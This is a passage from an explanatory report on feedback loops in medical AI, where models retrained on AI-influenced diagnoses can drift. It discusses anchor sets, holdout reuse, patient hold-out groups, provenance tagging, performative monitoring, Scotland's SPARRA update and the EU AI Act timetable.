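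In the second experiment, people had labelled about 70% of the photographs of activities as showing women. The first model labelled 90% that way, so δ was about 0.2. When people supplied half of the new labels, the limit allowed a rise of 40 points from the original 70%. That would exceed 100%, so the limit did not constrain the increase. The model reached 95% within 16 rounds. A developer could run the same check on a diagnostic model before its release, though the first model's error may understate δ.

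In the same experiment, the labels for each activity shifted further toward whichever gender was already the majority. Developers of a diagnostic model would therefore need to check calibration for each type of lesion.

The limit also requires a steady supply of labels from people whom the model hasn't influenced. If every pathologist sees the model's output, none of the new labels clearly qualifies. If m is zero, the formula gives no limit.

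### When a model's own labels help

Developers sometimes deliberately train a model on its own labels. In self-training, a model learns from a small labelled set, labels a larger unlabelled one, and then learns from both. Taori and Hashimoto note that this usually improves overall performance but may affect groups differently.

The same mechanism can produce both results. Suppose a model correctly labels 90% of 900 dark melanomas and 40% of 100 pink ones, and its errors within each colour are random. A new model trained on these labels learns the majority label for each colour, so it gets every dark melanoma right and every pink one wrong. Overall accuracy rises from 85% to 90%, while accuracy on pink melanomas falls from 40% to zero.

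Self-training helps when the first model is usually right and its mistakes are random, because the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. When the model is usually wrong about a recognisable group, self-training reinforces those errors, and if the group is small, they barely affect average accuracy.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe earlier work by Mobahi and colleagues in which each model learned from its predecessor's exact predictions, with no noise added. The first rounds smoothed out accidental patterns in the data and could improve the model, but later rounds smoothed away real patterns too, until the predictions shrank to zero.

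A small supply of human labels may not be enough to correct the model. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) studied decisions such as college admissions, in which applicants change their behaviour to meet the latest model's criteria. With one human label for every 20 from the model, the model came close to accepting everyone in several data sets. The rise in acceptances depends on applicants adapting to the model. Since moles don't adapt, a similar rise in positive diagnoses would need another cause, such as a developer lowering the diagnostic threshold at every retraining.

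## Reference standards kept free of AI influence

Taori and Hashimoto's limit on bias applies only if some new labels keep coming from people whom the model hasn't influenced. Developers can collect such labels in an anchor set, a group of cases whose reference diagnoses are independent of the models being trained or checked. Medicine has several kinds of reference standard that could provide these diagnoses, but the evidence on whether they would control a feedback loop comes from algebra and simulations.

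### What an anchor set needs

An anchor set has to be independent of every model in the chain, including old ones. Suppose a panel re-reads 500 slides without AI, but all 500 come from lesions that an earlier model flagged for biopsy. The panel's diagnoses are independent, but the selection of slides still depends on what the earlier model flagged, so researchers can use the set to find that model's false alarms but none of its misses.

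Using new images isn't always enough either. Pathology software usually cuts a scanned slide into small tiles. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* warns that if developers randomly split these tiles between training and test data, tiles from one slide can end up in both and inflate the results.

The anchor set also has to represent current patients. Davis and colleagues describe a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. In its first year, staff typically had to screen 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the hospital extended the model to a much broader group of patients, and the number rose to 136. Among the kinds of patients the model had covered from the start, the number was 22, so an anchor set drawn from them would have shown almost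 no change.

The reference set should include cases that the AI did not flag, because any disease it missed will be among them. In the earlier example, 2.5% of unflagged lesions were cancers, so a random sample would need about 120 unflagged lesions to have a 95% chance of including at least one cancer.

The reference diagnosis should also measure something that matters to the patient. A vote among pathologists shows which diagnosis most of them would give a lesion, but not whether the lesion would ever have caused harm.

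### Checking, training and wearing out

A developer can use anchor cases to check models or to train them, but can't use the same cases for both. A model may have memorised the label of a case it trained on, so a correct answer on that case is poor evidence of how the model will do on new patients. A developer who wants both uses has to divide the set at random before training and reserve one part for checking.

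Even a locked set loses value if the developer consults it often. Suppose a developer tries 20 modified models that are no better than the current one, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking better by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one will look better. If the developer picks that model, the anchor labels are still as accurate as before, but the model was chosen because it happens to suit these cases.

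In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed how large this effect can be, using artificial data. Each of 20,000 records had 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so there was nothing to learn. They used half the records for training and reserved the other half, the holdout set, for testing. A simulated analyst selected 500 measurements that seemed related to the label in both halves and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

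Their remedy is a program that controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. If a model does about equally well on the training and holdout data, the program only confirms this. If not, it reports the holdout score with some random noise added. In the same experiment, this prevented the false result.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) point out that existing methods of this kind need far more test cases than medical developers usually have. They simulated a developer who tested 50 modifications on the same 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every modification made it worse. When each test allowed a 10% risk of a false approval, the developer got at least one inferior model approved in 75% of simulations. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually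 fallen by 0.025 on average. This developer deliberately looked for modifications that suited the test cases, so ordinary reuse should do less damage.

With Feng and colleagues' method, the developer learns only whether a modification has passed, and the total risk of any false approval stays at 10%. Each test gets a share of that risk, and when a modification passes, later tests can reuse its share. In a simulation of a well-meaning developer with 800 test cases and up to 15 tests, the best version of the method approved 5.5 modifications on average, compared with 2 for a standard correction that never reuses a share. The disadvantage is that a developer whose modification fails doesn't learn by how much.

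Replacing old cases with new ones also limits how much a holdout set loses reliability through repeated use. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) recommends replacing cases because a holdout set goes out of date as the population changes.

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a US image collection set up during the COVID-19 pandemic, refreshes its test data by locking away part of each newly submitted group of cases, according to *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge*. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* describes sampling that balances patients' demographic characteristics. *MIDRC-MetricTree* explains that the locked set is for unbiased assessment of algorithms and for regulatory approval.

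Locking images away from developers doesn't make the labels independent of AI. If a radiologist used AI to read a newly submitted scan, the resulting label brings the AI's influence into the locked set. Refreshing an anchor set with new cases therefore risks contaminating it unless someone labels those cases without AI.

### Anchor labels in the threshold recursion

When a developer does train on anchor labels, they limit the drift of the model's threshold. In the earlier recursion, clinicians working alone have a threshold of h, they give the model a weight of w, and the developer sets each new model lower than its labels by b. Suppose a share a of the training labels now comes from an anchor set with its threshold at h, and the rest come from AI-assisted records:

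θₜ₊₁ = ah + (1 − a)[(1 − w)h + wθₜ] − b

The threshold comes to rest at:

θ = h − b/(1 − (1 − a)w)

The anchor labels have the same effect as reducing the weight from w to (1 − a)w. The table shows how far the threshold ends up below the clinicians' own when h is 1 and b is 0.2.

| Weight on the AI | Shift, no anchor | Model calls positive | Shift, 20% anchor labels | Model calls positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
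| 0.5 | 0.40 | 27.4% | 0.33 | 25.2% |
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 84.1% | 0.71 | 38.8% |
| 1 | No limit | Approaches 100% | 1.00 | 50.0% |

The anchor labels make the most difference where clinicians rely most on the AI. They can't reduce the shift below b, because the developer would subtract b even from perfect labels.

Old anchor labels work better than new ones if the clinicians' own threshold drifts towards the model's. In that case, both thresholds fall indefinitely without an anchor. If 20% of the labels are stored diagnoses that stay at the original threshold, both thresholds eventually settle b/a below it (1.0 in this example), though this can take dozens of generations. If the anchor labels are instead new unaided readings by the same drifting clinicians, both thresholds keep falling. With the earlier numbers (a weight of 0.5 and clinicians who close a tenth of the gap each time), the new readings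 slow the fall only from 0.033 to 0.029 per generation.

The formula assumes that a new model averages the thresholds behind its training labels, which many models would not do. Suppose assisted clinicians label a certain kind of lesion melanoma, but it is labeled a nevus in the anchor set. Four in five training labels for that kind of lesion are then "melanoma", so the anchor set does not change the output of a model that picks the more common label.

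To avoid this, a developer could train on all the labels but set the threshold using only the anchor cases. The shift would then be just b, however much clinicians relied on the AI. But the developer would need a separate anchor set to check the result.

### Archives and expert panels

The table compares five possible sources of anchor cases.

| Source | Independent of the models | Current patients | Includes unflagged cases | Measures harm |
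|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases diagnosed before AI | If no earlier software was involved | No | Yes, if doctors tested them | No |
| Panel reading without AI | If AI hasn't shifted the readers' thresholds | Yes | If someone samples them at random | No |
| Molecular test or surgical specimen | Usually | Yes | Seldom | Partly |
| Long follow-up without treatment | If AI doesn't decide who leaves monitoring | No, results come years later | If doctors monitor them | Yes |
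| Patients or sites randomly kept without AI | If the clinicians' own threshold hasn't moved | Yes | Yes, if doctors test them | Depends on the outcome |

Old archives take the least work to use because they already contain diagnoses. But software may have produced some of those diagnoses, as it may have for some ECG labels in PTB-XL. A hospital would have to find out when it introduced each program, including those that only sorted or coded reports.

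Developers may also have already trained their programs on a public archive. *Deep learning performance on MRI prostate gland segmentation* tested two commercial programs that outline the prostate on scans. One had been trained on public collections, including ProstateX. A later public collection also includes ProstateX data, so a researcher who tested that program on the later collection could unknowingly use scans it was trained on. The study avoided this by using hospital scans that were new to both programs.

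*Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, a review of AI for fungal infections of the skin and nails, found that 5 of 33 studies reused images from the same institution's earlier publications without saying so. In one group of studies, the training and test images overlapped.

A panel can label current cases, but this takes a lot of expert time. In the study by Haggenmüller and colleagues, the eight pathologists each read 792 lesions, for a total of 6,336 readings. At an assumed five minutes per reading, that is 528 hours of work. The Kentucky registry's blinded review of 600 reports took less expert time because most reports needed only two readers.

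A panel's threshold also depends on how researchers word the question. Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, interviewed 12 people at Google Health who worked on collecting labels from doctors. One radiology specialist said that asking readers how confident they are that a condition may be present could add unpredictable noise. When the aim is to miss few cases, the specialist preferred asking whether the condition can be ruled out. In one pathology project, half the readers understood a question one way and half another, which made at least half the data useless.

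Readers' diagnoses also depend on how common they expect a disease to be. Freeman and colleagues note that readers may start to under-diagnose a disease if it is more common in the test set than in their clinics. One team therefore told its readers to imagine a clinic in a region where the condition was relatively common. A hospital that repeats a panel review every year would need to keep the wording of its instructions and the mix of cases the same, or it could mistake a change in the review for a change in the AI.

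Pathologists who use AI every day may also have adopted its diagnostic threshold, or lost some of their unaided skill, as the Polish endoscopists may have.

### Laboratory tests, surgery and follow-up

A molecular test doesn't depend on the appearance that the model and the doctor both judge, so the model has no influence on the result. For example, a laboratory can check a model that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis by testing patients' sputum for the bacteria's DNA. But testing every patient costs money, and the test misses some patients who have few bacteria in their sputum. It can also stay positive after successful treatment because it detects DNA from dead bacteria.

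No equally independent test exists for moles. Developers calibrated gene-activity tests for melanoma largely on lesions that pathologists had already diagnosed, so the tests may reproduce the pathologists' threshold for diagnosing melanoma. Doctors also tend to order these tests only for doubtful lesions.

Surgery can provide more tissue than a doctor had for the first diagnosis. The lung-nodule experiment by He and colleagues used surgical specimens for the malignant nodules and three years of follow-up for the benign ones. It had to exclude nodules with neither kind of evidence, which may well include the hardest to diagnose. If AI advice influenced who had an operation, it also influenced which nodules had surgical specimens. For a mole, the pathologist's first diagnosis is usually based on the removed lesion itself, so no better specimen will follow.

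Following untreated patients over time, as with the benign nodules, comes closest to measuring harm, but it is slow. If a developer releases a new model every year, a model will be five versions out of date by the time a five-year follow-up ends.

Follow-up can also fail when patients leave monitoring for treatment. Suppose doctors monitor 100 doubtful lesions and remove 30 that begin to look worse. If only 2 of the other 70 turn out to be dangerous, the whole group may appear fairly safe, even though the 30 could include most of the dangerous lesions. Nobody can find out how those 30 would have developed if left alone. If doctors use AI to decide which lesions look worse, the model influences the anchor set too. Doctors also can't leave suspected melanomas in place just to obtain labels, so this method suits only conditions for which monitoring is already accepted.

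### Patients kept without AI

Liley and colleagues, in work on model updating, briefly suggested withholding risk scores from some patients and retraining on those patients alone. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea. Patients in the holdout group can have the same treatments as everyone else, but their doctors don't see a score. A model trained on their outcomes estimates the risk under ordinary care. Training on patients who had a score but no treatment would not give this estimate, because a low score may be why they went untreated.

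A larger hold-out group leaves more patients without a score, but it makes the next score more accurate for everyone else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express this trade-off as a total cost:

total cost = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

N is the number of patients, and n the number in the hold-out group. k₁ is the average harm to a patient without a score, measured, for example, by the chance of developing the disease. k₂(n) is the average harm to a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n people. k₂(n) falls as n grows, but by less and less, so the total harm is lowest at some n between 0 and N. If the model's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, the best n grows with the square root of N. A population 100 times larger then needs a hold-out group only 10 times larger.

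They applied the method to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best hold-out size was 10,271, or 2.6%, with a 90% confidence interval of 8,103 to 12,438. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions, gave 13,313. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring toward a larger group, because the total cost can rise faster when the group is too small than when it is too large.

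Based on their figures, going without a score would lead to between 17 and 32 extra cases of pre-eclampsia among the 10,271 women in the hold-out group, depending on which of the paper's two values for k₁ is right. The score would prevent between about 630 and 1,230 cases among women outside the group. These numbers are only illustrative, because Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues had no access to the original data and used synthetic records to estimate how accuracy improves with more patients. Their formula also uses a 63% reduction in risk from aspirin, whereas their text gives 37%.

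Patients in the hold-out group bear a risk for the benefit of others, which is ethically difficult. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) explain why the usual justification for a randomised trial doesn't apply. Researchers may randomise patients when doctors don't know which treatment is better, but here the hospital already believes that the score helps patients, since otherwise it would have no reason to use it. A patient who doesn't know about the hold-out group might also reasonably expect the doctor to have a score.

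Chislett and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the group:

- Random selection of individuals gives the most representative data, but asking for consent would probably make the group less representative.
- Random selection of whole hospitals or areas gives neighbours the same care, but makes care depend on where people live. A few hospitals may also not represent the country.
- Asking for volunteers respects patients' choice, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the next model may be less accurate for groups that seldom volunteer.

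Chislett and colleagues conclude that whether a hold-out group is acceptable depends on the setting. SPARRA, the Scottish model, predicts emergency admissions over the coming year, and its score is one of many things a general practitioner considers. Withholding it would probably do little immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its predictions every 15 minutes for hospital patients who may need life-saving treatment and may be too ill to consent. The researchers would not accept a hold-out group in that setting, even with consent.

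Refusing to keep a hold-out group, whose patients are treated without the risk score, can also do harm. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, if risks keep changing and a more accurate score helps patients more, then in a large enough population a hold-out group eventually leads to less total harm than either never updating the model or retraining it on patients whose care it influenced. Unfortunately, a distorted score is likely to do the most harm in the same settings where going without a score is most dangerous.

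Hold-out groups for retraining are not yet standard practice. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial in Wales that introduced a model for emergency admissions into primary care in stages, in random order. Patients whose doctors didn't yet have the model served as a comparison group. The trial measured the effects of introducing the model, but the same design could supply labels for retraining.

A hospital can often get an AI-free diagnostic label without depriving anyone of AI, because reading a slide doesn't change the lesion and the pathologist can read it again with the model's output. For a random 5% of cases, the archive could keep the pathologist's diagnoses from before and after she saw that output. She might take less care over the first diagnosis because she can still revise it, and her diagnostic threshold may already have moved towards the model's. Pathologists at a site that has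 never used the model wouldn't have this shift in threshold, which is an argument for keeping some sites entirely free of AI.

Recording a diagnosis before seeing the model's output doesn't help where the model affects treatment or determines who has a biopsy. In those cases, the reference standard must come from patients whose care the model hasn't influenced.

### How many cases an audit needs

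A hospital could audit a model by comparing the melanoma rate in a random group read with AI and another read without it. In the threshold example, AI eventually raised the recorded rate from 15.9% to 21.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs:

N = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With the unrounded rates, this gives roughly 830 cases per group, or 1,660 in all. To detect the drift after just one generation, when the recorded rate in the example is only 18.4%, the audit would need about 3,450 cases per group.

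An audit can need fewer cases if pathologists read the same lesions with and without AI. With two separate groups of lesions, one may contain more melanomas by chance, and the audit has to be large enough to rule that out. When the lesions are the same, the comparison depends only on the diagnoses that change between readings.

If AI only lowers the threshold, 5.3% of the diagnoses change, all from nevus to melanoma. Six changes in the same direction are enough for statistical significance, because if both directions were equally likely, the chance of all six matching would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. About 150 lesions give an 80% chance of at least six changes.

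Real readers also change their minds for reasons unrelated to AI. If another 5% of diagnoses change in each direction, the audit needs about 420 lesions. The saving shrinks as readers become less consistent, and disappears if they are completely inconsistent. Each lesion also needs two readings, and the AI-assisted reading should come first for half the lesions so that practice doesn't favour either kind of reading.

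Even these numbers may be too high for a small hospital. Davis and colleagues warn that a hospital with too few patients can't distinguish a real change in performance from noise. They suggest that hospitals could monitor models jointly through the networks they already use to exchange health records.

An audit of this kind measures whether AI changes diagnoses. Determining whether AI makes them worse requires a reference diagnosis for each case, not just an overall melanoma rate.

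### When the old standard is wrong

An anchor set can be free of AI influence and still be wrong. In Freeman and colleagues' interviews, one team had asked several experts to grade glaucoma risk from eye photographs on a four-level scale, and one photograph received all four grades. The eight pathologists in the study by Haggenmüller and colleagues differed by as much as 10 percentage points in how often they diagnosed invasive melanoma. That is nearly twice the 5.3 points the audit is trying to detect, so replacing one pathologist with another could easily look like an effect of AI. The same people therefore have to read both sets of cases in any comparison.

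A more serious problem arises when unaided doctors are wrong in the same direction. The anchor labels in the recursion pull the model towards h, whether or not h is the right threshold. If AI-assisted diagnoses are more accurate, as they were among the medical students, training on unaided labels could make the next model worse. Unaided readings are therefore better suited to detecting AI's influence than to defining the correct diagnosis.

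Disease definitions also change for good reasons. In 2016 an international group of pathologists renamed one kind of slow-growing thyroid tumour so that it no longer counted as cancer. A model that followed the new definition would seem to miss cancers if it were judged against an older anchor set. Retraining it on the old labels would bring back cancer diagnoses that pathologists had abandoned.

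Re-reading the same slides under both definitions can separate a deliberate change from drift. Suppose a hospital adopts both AI and a broader definition of melanoma between 2020 and 2026, and its recorded melanoma rate rises from 16% to 24%. Pathologists then re-read random samples from both years without AI and without knowing the year, applying each written definition in turn:

| Slides | Rate recorded at the time | Re-read, old definition | Re-read, new definition |
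|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16% | 16% | 20% |
| 2026 | 24% | 17% | 21% |

Re-reading the 2020 slides under the old definition gives 16% again, so there is no sign that readers have started applying it differently. The 2026 slides give 17% under the same definition, which suggests that 1 point of the rise comes from a change in the patients. The new definition adds 4 points, bringing the rate to 21%. The remaining 3 points are the difference between unaided re-reading and the 24% that pathologists recorded with AI.

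AI may explain those 3 points, but so may other differences between daily work and a re-reading exercise, such as time pressure or access to the patient's history. Cases that pathologists had read without AI in 2026 would help distinguish between these explanations. If the recorded rate in those cases was 21%, AI would be the likely cause.

The Massachusetts pathologists who re-read 20-year-old lesions may have been following new rules or applying the old ones more strictly, and a single re-reading can't distinguish between the two.

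The method works only if readers can still apply the old definition as their predecessors did. When an expert told Freeman and colleagues' interviewee how he or she diagnosed glaucoma, the answer was "I know it when I see it", and written criteria can't fully capture that kind of judgement. AI may also have influenced the new definition. If the committee that wrote it relied on AI-assisted diagnoses, some of the 4 points that look deliberate come from the model.

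Re-reading the slides also can't show which definition is better for patients, because that depends on whether the additional patients diagnosed under the new definition would have come to harm without treatment.

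## Data tagging, update rules and regulation

An audit can measure how much AI changes diagnoses in a few hundred cases. For the rest of the archive, a developer depends on what the hospital recorded at the time. A provenance record stored with each diagnosis could document the AI's role in it. Such records exist mainly as proposals and draft standards, and no hospital appears to have shown that they control a feedback loop.

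### What a useful record holds

For the mole in the story, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the mole | What a developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | Nevus, low confidence | What the pathologist would have recorded alone |
| AI output and version | "Suspicious", version 2.1 | Which model could have influenced her |
| Final diagnosis | Melanoma in situ | The label |
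| Change | She switched from nevus after seeing the flag | Whether the AI probably changed the label |
| Reason for the biopsy | The dermatologist's own suspicion | Whether a model helped to select the case |

The pathologist's first reading is the most informative field and the hardest to collect, because she has to record it before the software shows its output. If she fills in both readings afterwards, the first is only her recollection.

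The record should also cover cases in which the AI flagged nothing. The NHS readers missed more cancers when the tool left them unmarked, so the absence of a flag can also influence a diagnosis. A tag that the software adds only when a clinician accepts a suggestion would probably miss those cases.

### What existing standards can store

HL7, an organisation that sets standards for health data, is developing a label for AI-influenced records. Its draft guide for FHIR, a common format for exchanging medical records, is *AI Transparency on FHIR*, which requires every record that AI has influenced to carry the code AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence Asserted". A hospital can attach the code to a whole report or to one part of it, such as a note that AI wrote. Older HL7 formats and DICOM, the standard format for medical images, can also carry the code.

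The label alone gives little information about the diagnosis, since HL7 defines it as covering any influence by any kind of AI. If software tidied the wording of 800 reports out of 1,000, showed a diagnostic score in 300 of those, and changed the diagnosis in 20, all 800 would carry the label. A separate provenance record can hold the details that HL7 lists, including the model, its input and its output, but the guide doesn't always require one. The guide is also very new. HL7's *Validation Results for AITransparency*, from the guide's first ballot, states that HL7 had never published the guide before.

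DICOM already has some of the necessary fields. Its structured reports can record whether a person or a device made an observation, and whether a named person verified the report. Its format for outlined regions, such as tumours, distinguishes manual, semi-automatic and automatic outlines and can include the algorithm's name. But a report that lists a radiologist as the observer doesn't show whether she looked at a device's findings first.

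Cancer registries in North America record what kind of evidence confirmed a diagnosis, such as microscopy. The mole's diagnosis would count as confirmed by microscopy with or without the flag. To pass on information about the AI's role, a registry would need an additional field, and laboratories would have to fill it in.

### Counting AI-influenced cases

Stummer (2026), in *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems*, proposes to stop retraining automatically when too many training cases carry such tags. The proposal has three steps:

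1. When a clinician includes an AI suggestion in a patient's record, the system tags the entry with the model's version, its confidence and whether the clinician modified the suggestion.
2. The system tracks the share of tagged entries in each possible training set, broken down by model, diagnostic code and period.
3. If the share exceeds a limit, automatic retraining pauses while people check whether the AI is amplifying errors or clinicians are simply accepting good advice.

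Stummer suggests 15% as a starting limit but offers no data for that figure. Nobody has tested the design, and Stummer knows of no hospital that uses it. The paper lists several drawbacks: record systems may not expose the necessary information, a badly chosen limit could block harmless updates or allow harmful ones, and clinicians may see the tags as surveillance of their judgement.

The result depends heavily on which diagnoses count as influenced. In the earlier example of 10,000 unaided and 2,000 assisted diagnoses, the share is 17% if every assisted case counts, and retraining pauses at once. If pathologists changed 12% of the 2,000 and only those count, the share is 2%. Stummer's definition falls between these two, because it includes accepted suggestions that match what the clinician would have written anyway.

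In the threshold recursion, a 15% limit on AI-assisted labels would be strict. If the other 85% of labels stay at the clinicians' original threshold, the model's threshold settles at most 0.24 below that original, even when clinicians copy every flag. The developer's adjustment accounts for 0.2 of this difference. But keeping to the limit would require about 17 new unaided diagnoses for every 3 assisted ones, which is unrealistic once a hospital uses AI for most of its cases.

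### Excluding, down-weighting and re-reading

Excluding every AI-influenced case is simple, but it removes recent patients and may skew the remaining data. Suppose a laboratory reads 700 easy lesions in a year, of which 5% are melanomas, and 300 difficult ones, of which 30% are melanomas. If pathologists consult the AI only on the difficult lesions, exclusion lowers the melanoma rate in that year's data from 12.5% to 5% and leaves no difficult lesions from that year for training the next model.

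Excluding only the cases where the pathologist accepted the AI's suggestion can be worse. If the AI flags 100 lesions and pathologists accept 70, this rule keeps only the 30 flagged lesions that they called benign. The next model would then learn that the kinds of lesions the earlier model flagged are benign. The rules that Adam and colleagues tried also discard cases according to what the model predicted, as does the removal of patients with alerts in the CHARTwatch study.

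In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) measured what developers lose by dropping data when the labels are sound. They used about 11,300 weekly records from 496 young people with type 1 diabetes to predict weeks with repeated episodes of very high blood sugar. Glucose sensors supplied the labels, so clinicians' reliance on AI could not have changed the recorded diagnosis. They divided each dataset into six periods and simulated four ways of updating a model.

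Models retrained on all past data had the highest and most stable AUC, and models retrained on a much smaller random sample did about as well. Models retrained on only the latest period were less stable, and their performance differed more between patients grouped by sex, age, or their caregivers' education and income. Models that were never retrained also had a lower AUC overall, though they weren't the worst in every dataset. Since a small random sample did nearly as well as the full data, the latest-period models were probably harmed more by the narrow choice of patients than by having fewer records. Excluding AI-influenced cases would also narrow the data, but towards older records.

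A developer can instead keep the influenced cases and give them less weight in training. At a quarter of the normal weight, the 2,000 assisted diagnoses would make up 4.8% of the total weight, down from 17%. This works only where unaided cases of the same kind exist. If a type of lesion appears only in the assisted records and all its labels are wrong, the model still has no correct labels to learn from.

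Stummer proposes a related weight, a score from 0 to 1 for how likely a code is to reflect the patient's condition rather than billing or convenience. The system would compare each code with how common the disease is among similar patients, the patient's other codes and the institution's past coding. Stummer warns that the score could give a false sense of precision. It could also give a low weight to a correct diagnosis of a rare disease because the disease is unexpected.

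Re-reading keeps recent patients in the data and can correct their labels, but it takes expert time. Three readings of each of the 2,000 assisted cases, at five minutes per reading, would take 500 hours. If the provenance record shows which diagnoses changed after the AI's output appeared, the panel can re-read just those 240 in 60 hours. This narrower review would miss errors that the pathologist and the AI made independently, but the AI didn't cause those. Like the panels that label an anchor set, these readers shouldn't see the AI's output.

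If first readings are recorded, a developer could also train on them directly, without the panel. This removes the immediate effect of the AI's advice but also loses any improvement the advice brought, such as the medical students' gain in accuracy.

### Monitoring when treatment hides the outcome

Tags can also help with monitoring. A hospital monitoring a sepsis prediction model needs to know how often patients would have become ill without treatment, but it treats many of those the model flags. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to monitor such a model using only patients who received ordinary care. Four of the six authors work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

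The untreated patients are mostly those with low scores, so the model's overall error rate among them is misleading. The method instead checks calibration at each level of predicted risk. If untreated patients with a score of 30% used to have the outcome 30% of the time and now have it 40% of the time, the model has become less accurate. The method adds up these deviations over time and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit calculated to keep false alarms at a chosen rate.

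This works under either of two assumptions. The first is that doctors decide whom to treat using only the score and the other factors in the analysis. In that case, treated and untreated patients with the same score and factors would have had the same risk under ordinary care.

The second assumption allows doctors to act on information that the analysis lacks, provided that the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose patients with a score of 30% would have the outcome 30% of the time under ordinary care, but those left untreated have it 24% of the time because doctors recognise and treat the sicker ones. If the untreated rate later rises to 34% and the gap is still 6 points, the true rate has risen by 10 points. But if doctors have also become worse at recognising the sicker patients, part of the rise could come from more of those patients being left untreated.

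Feng and colleagues simulated three levels of trust in the model, in which the chance of treatment rose slowly, moderately or steeply with predicted risk. The model's errors were largest for patients with the highest scores. The table shows what their settings imply for patients with a predicted risk of 70%, assuming nothing else affects treatment.

| Trust in the model | Treated | Untreated patients per 1,000 |
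|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 498 |
| Medium | 70% | 300 |
| High | 99.4% | 6 |

When trust was high, the method took longer to detect the errors, because doctors treated nearly all the patients whose outcomes would have revealed the errors. An alternative method, which gives more weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones, never detected the problem at the highest level of trust. High trust doesn't always delay detection, because if a model's errors mainly affect low-risk patients, many of those patients remain untreated.

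Feng and colleagues also applied the method retrospectively to 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia. Monitoring from December 2019 raised an alarm in late 2020. The cause could have been the pandemic, a different mix of patients or a change in how the department used anti-nausea drugs. A continually retrained version caused no alarm, and its AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. An AUC of 0.59 is only slightly better than chance, so a model can pass a calibration check and still be of little use.

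Retraining also complicates the check. In the simulations, retraining corrected small shifts before the monitor detected them but was slow to correct large ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), required developers to keep the data for updating a model separate from the data for monitoring it.

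Hospitals must also decide what kind of deterioration should raise an alarm. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, compare three criteria for a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The first checks how often the model's positive and negative predictions are correct overall, the second checks this within chosen groups of patients, and the third checks that no group's predicted risks are too extreme. The first is the easiest to interpret but can miss a problem in one group. The third is the most sensitive, but its alarms may concern very few patients or a fault the model had from the start.

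A hospital can apply these criteria to ordinary records or to data from patients whose treatment it assigned at random. Ordinary records are open to several biases, including what Feng and colleagues call circular definitions. Staff may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient because the model predicted a readmission, so the prediction helps to produce the outcome that seems to confirm it. A similar bias arises when a pathologist records melanoma because a model flagged it.

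Leaving out treated patients wouldn't solve that problem, because the method assumes the recorded outcomes are right. In the mole archive, a lesion that a pathologist read without AI is the equivalent of an untreated patient. A provenance record could identify these lesions, but only if the laboratory still has some.

### How Scotland updated SPARRA

When SPARRA's developers updated the model, they had no patients whose care the previous version could not have affected. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, version 3 had been in use since about 2012, and they trained version 4 on the records of about 4.8 million residents between 2013 and 2018.

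Version 4 could underestimate risk because successful care lowers the rate of bad outcomes in its training data. If version 3 estimated a 40% risk for certain patients and extra follow-up lowered it to 25%, version 4 would estimate 25%.

The developers therefore proposed to show doctors the higher of the two scores, here 40%. Ideally, a doctor would act on version 3 first and then on version 4, but the developers considered that impractical. Taking the higher score slightly worsened the AUC and calibration.

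The rule would also block some justified decreases in scores. If a new drug, rather than a warning from version 3, had lowered the patient's risk to 25%, the doctor would still see 40%. And if every future version followed the same rule, no patient's score could fall below the highest estimate that any version had given, even an outdated one.

Version 4 had an AUC of 0.799, compared with 0.781 for version 3. When each version's 50,000 highest-ranked people were compared, about 4,000 more in version 4's group were later admitted or died. Version 4 may owe some of that advantage to the fact that any admission version 3 helped to prevent counted against its accuracy. The developers couldn't measure this effect because doctors throughout Scotland had access to the scores.

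### The rules in Europe and the United States

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and must address any remaining loops with suitable measures.

The Act is in force, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, but this clause doesn't yet apply to medical devices. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. The new date for AI in medical devices is 2 August 2028, a year later than before, according to *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The EU's existing medical device rules still apply to these devices.

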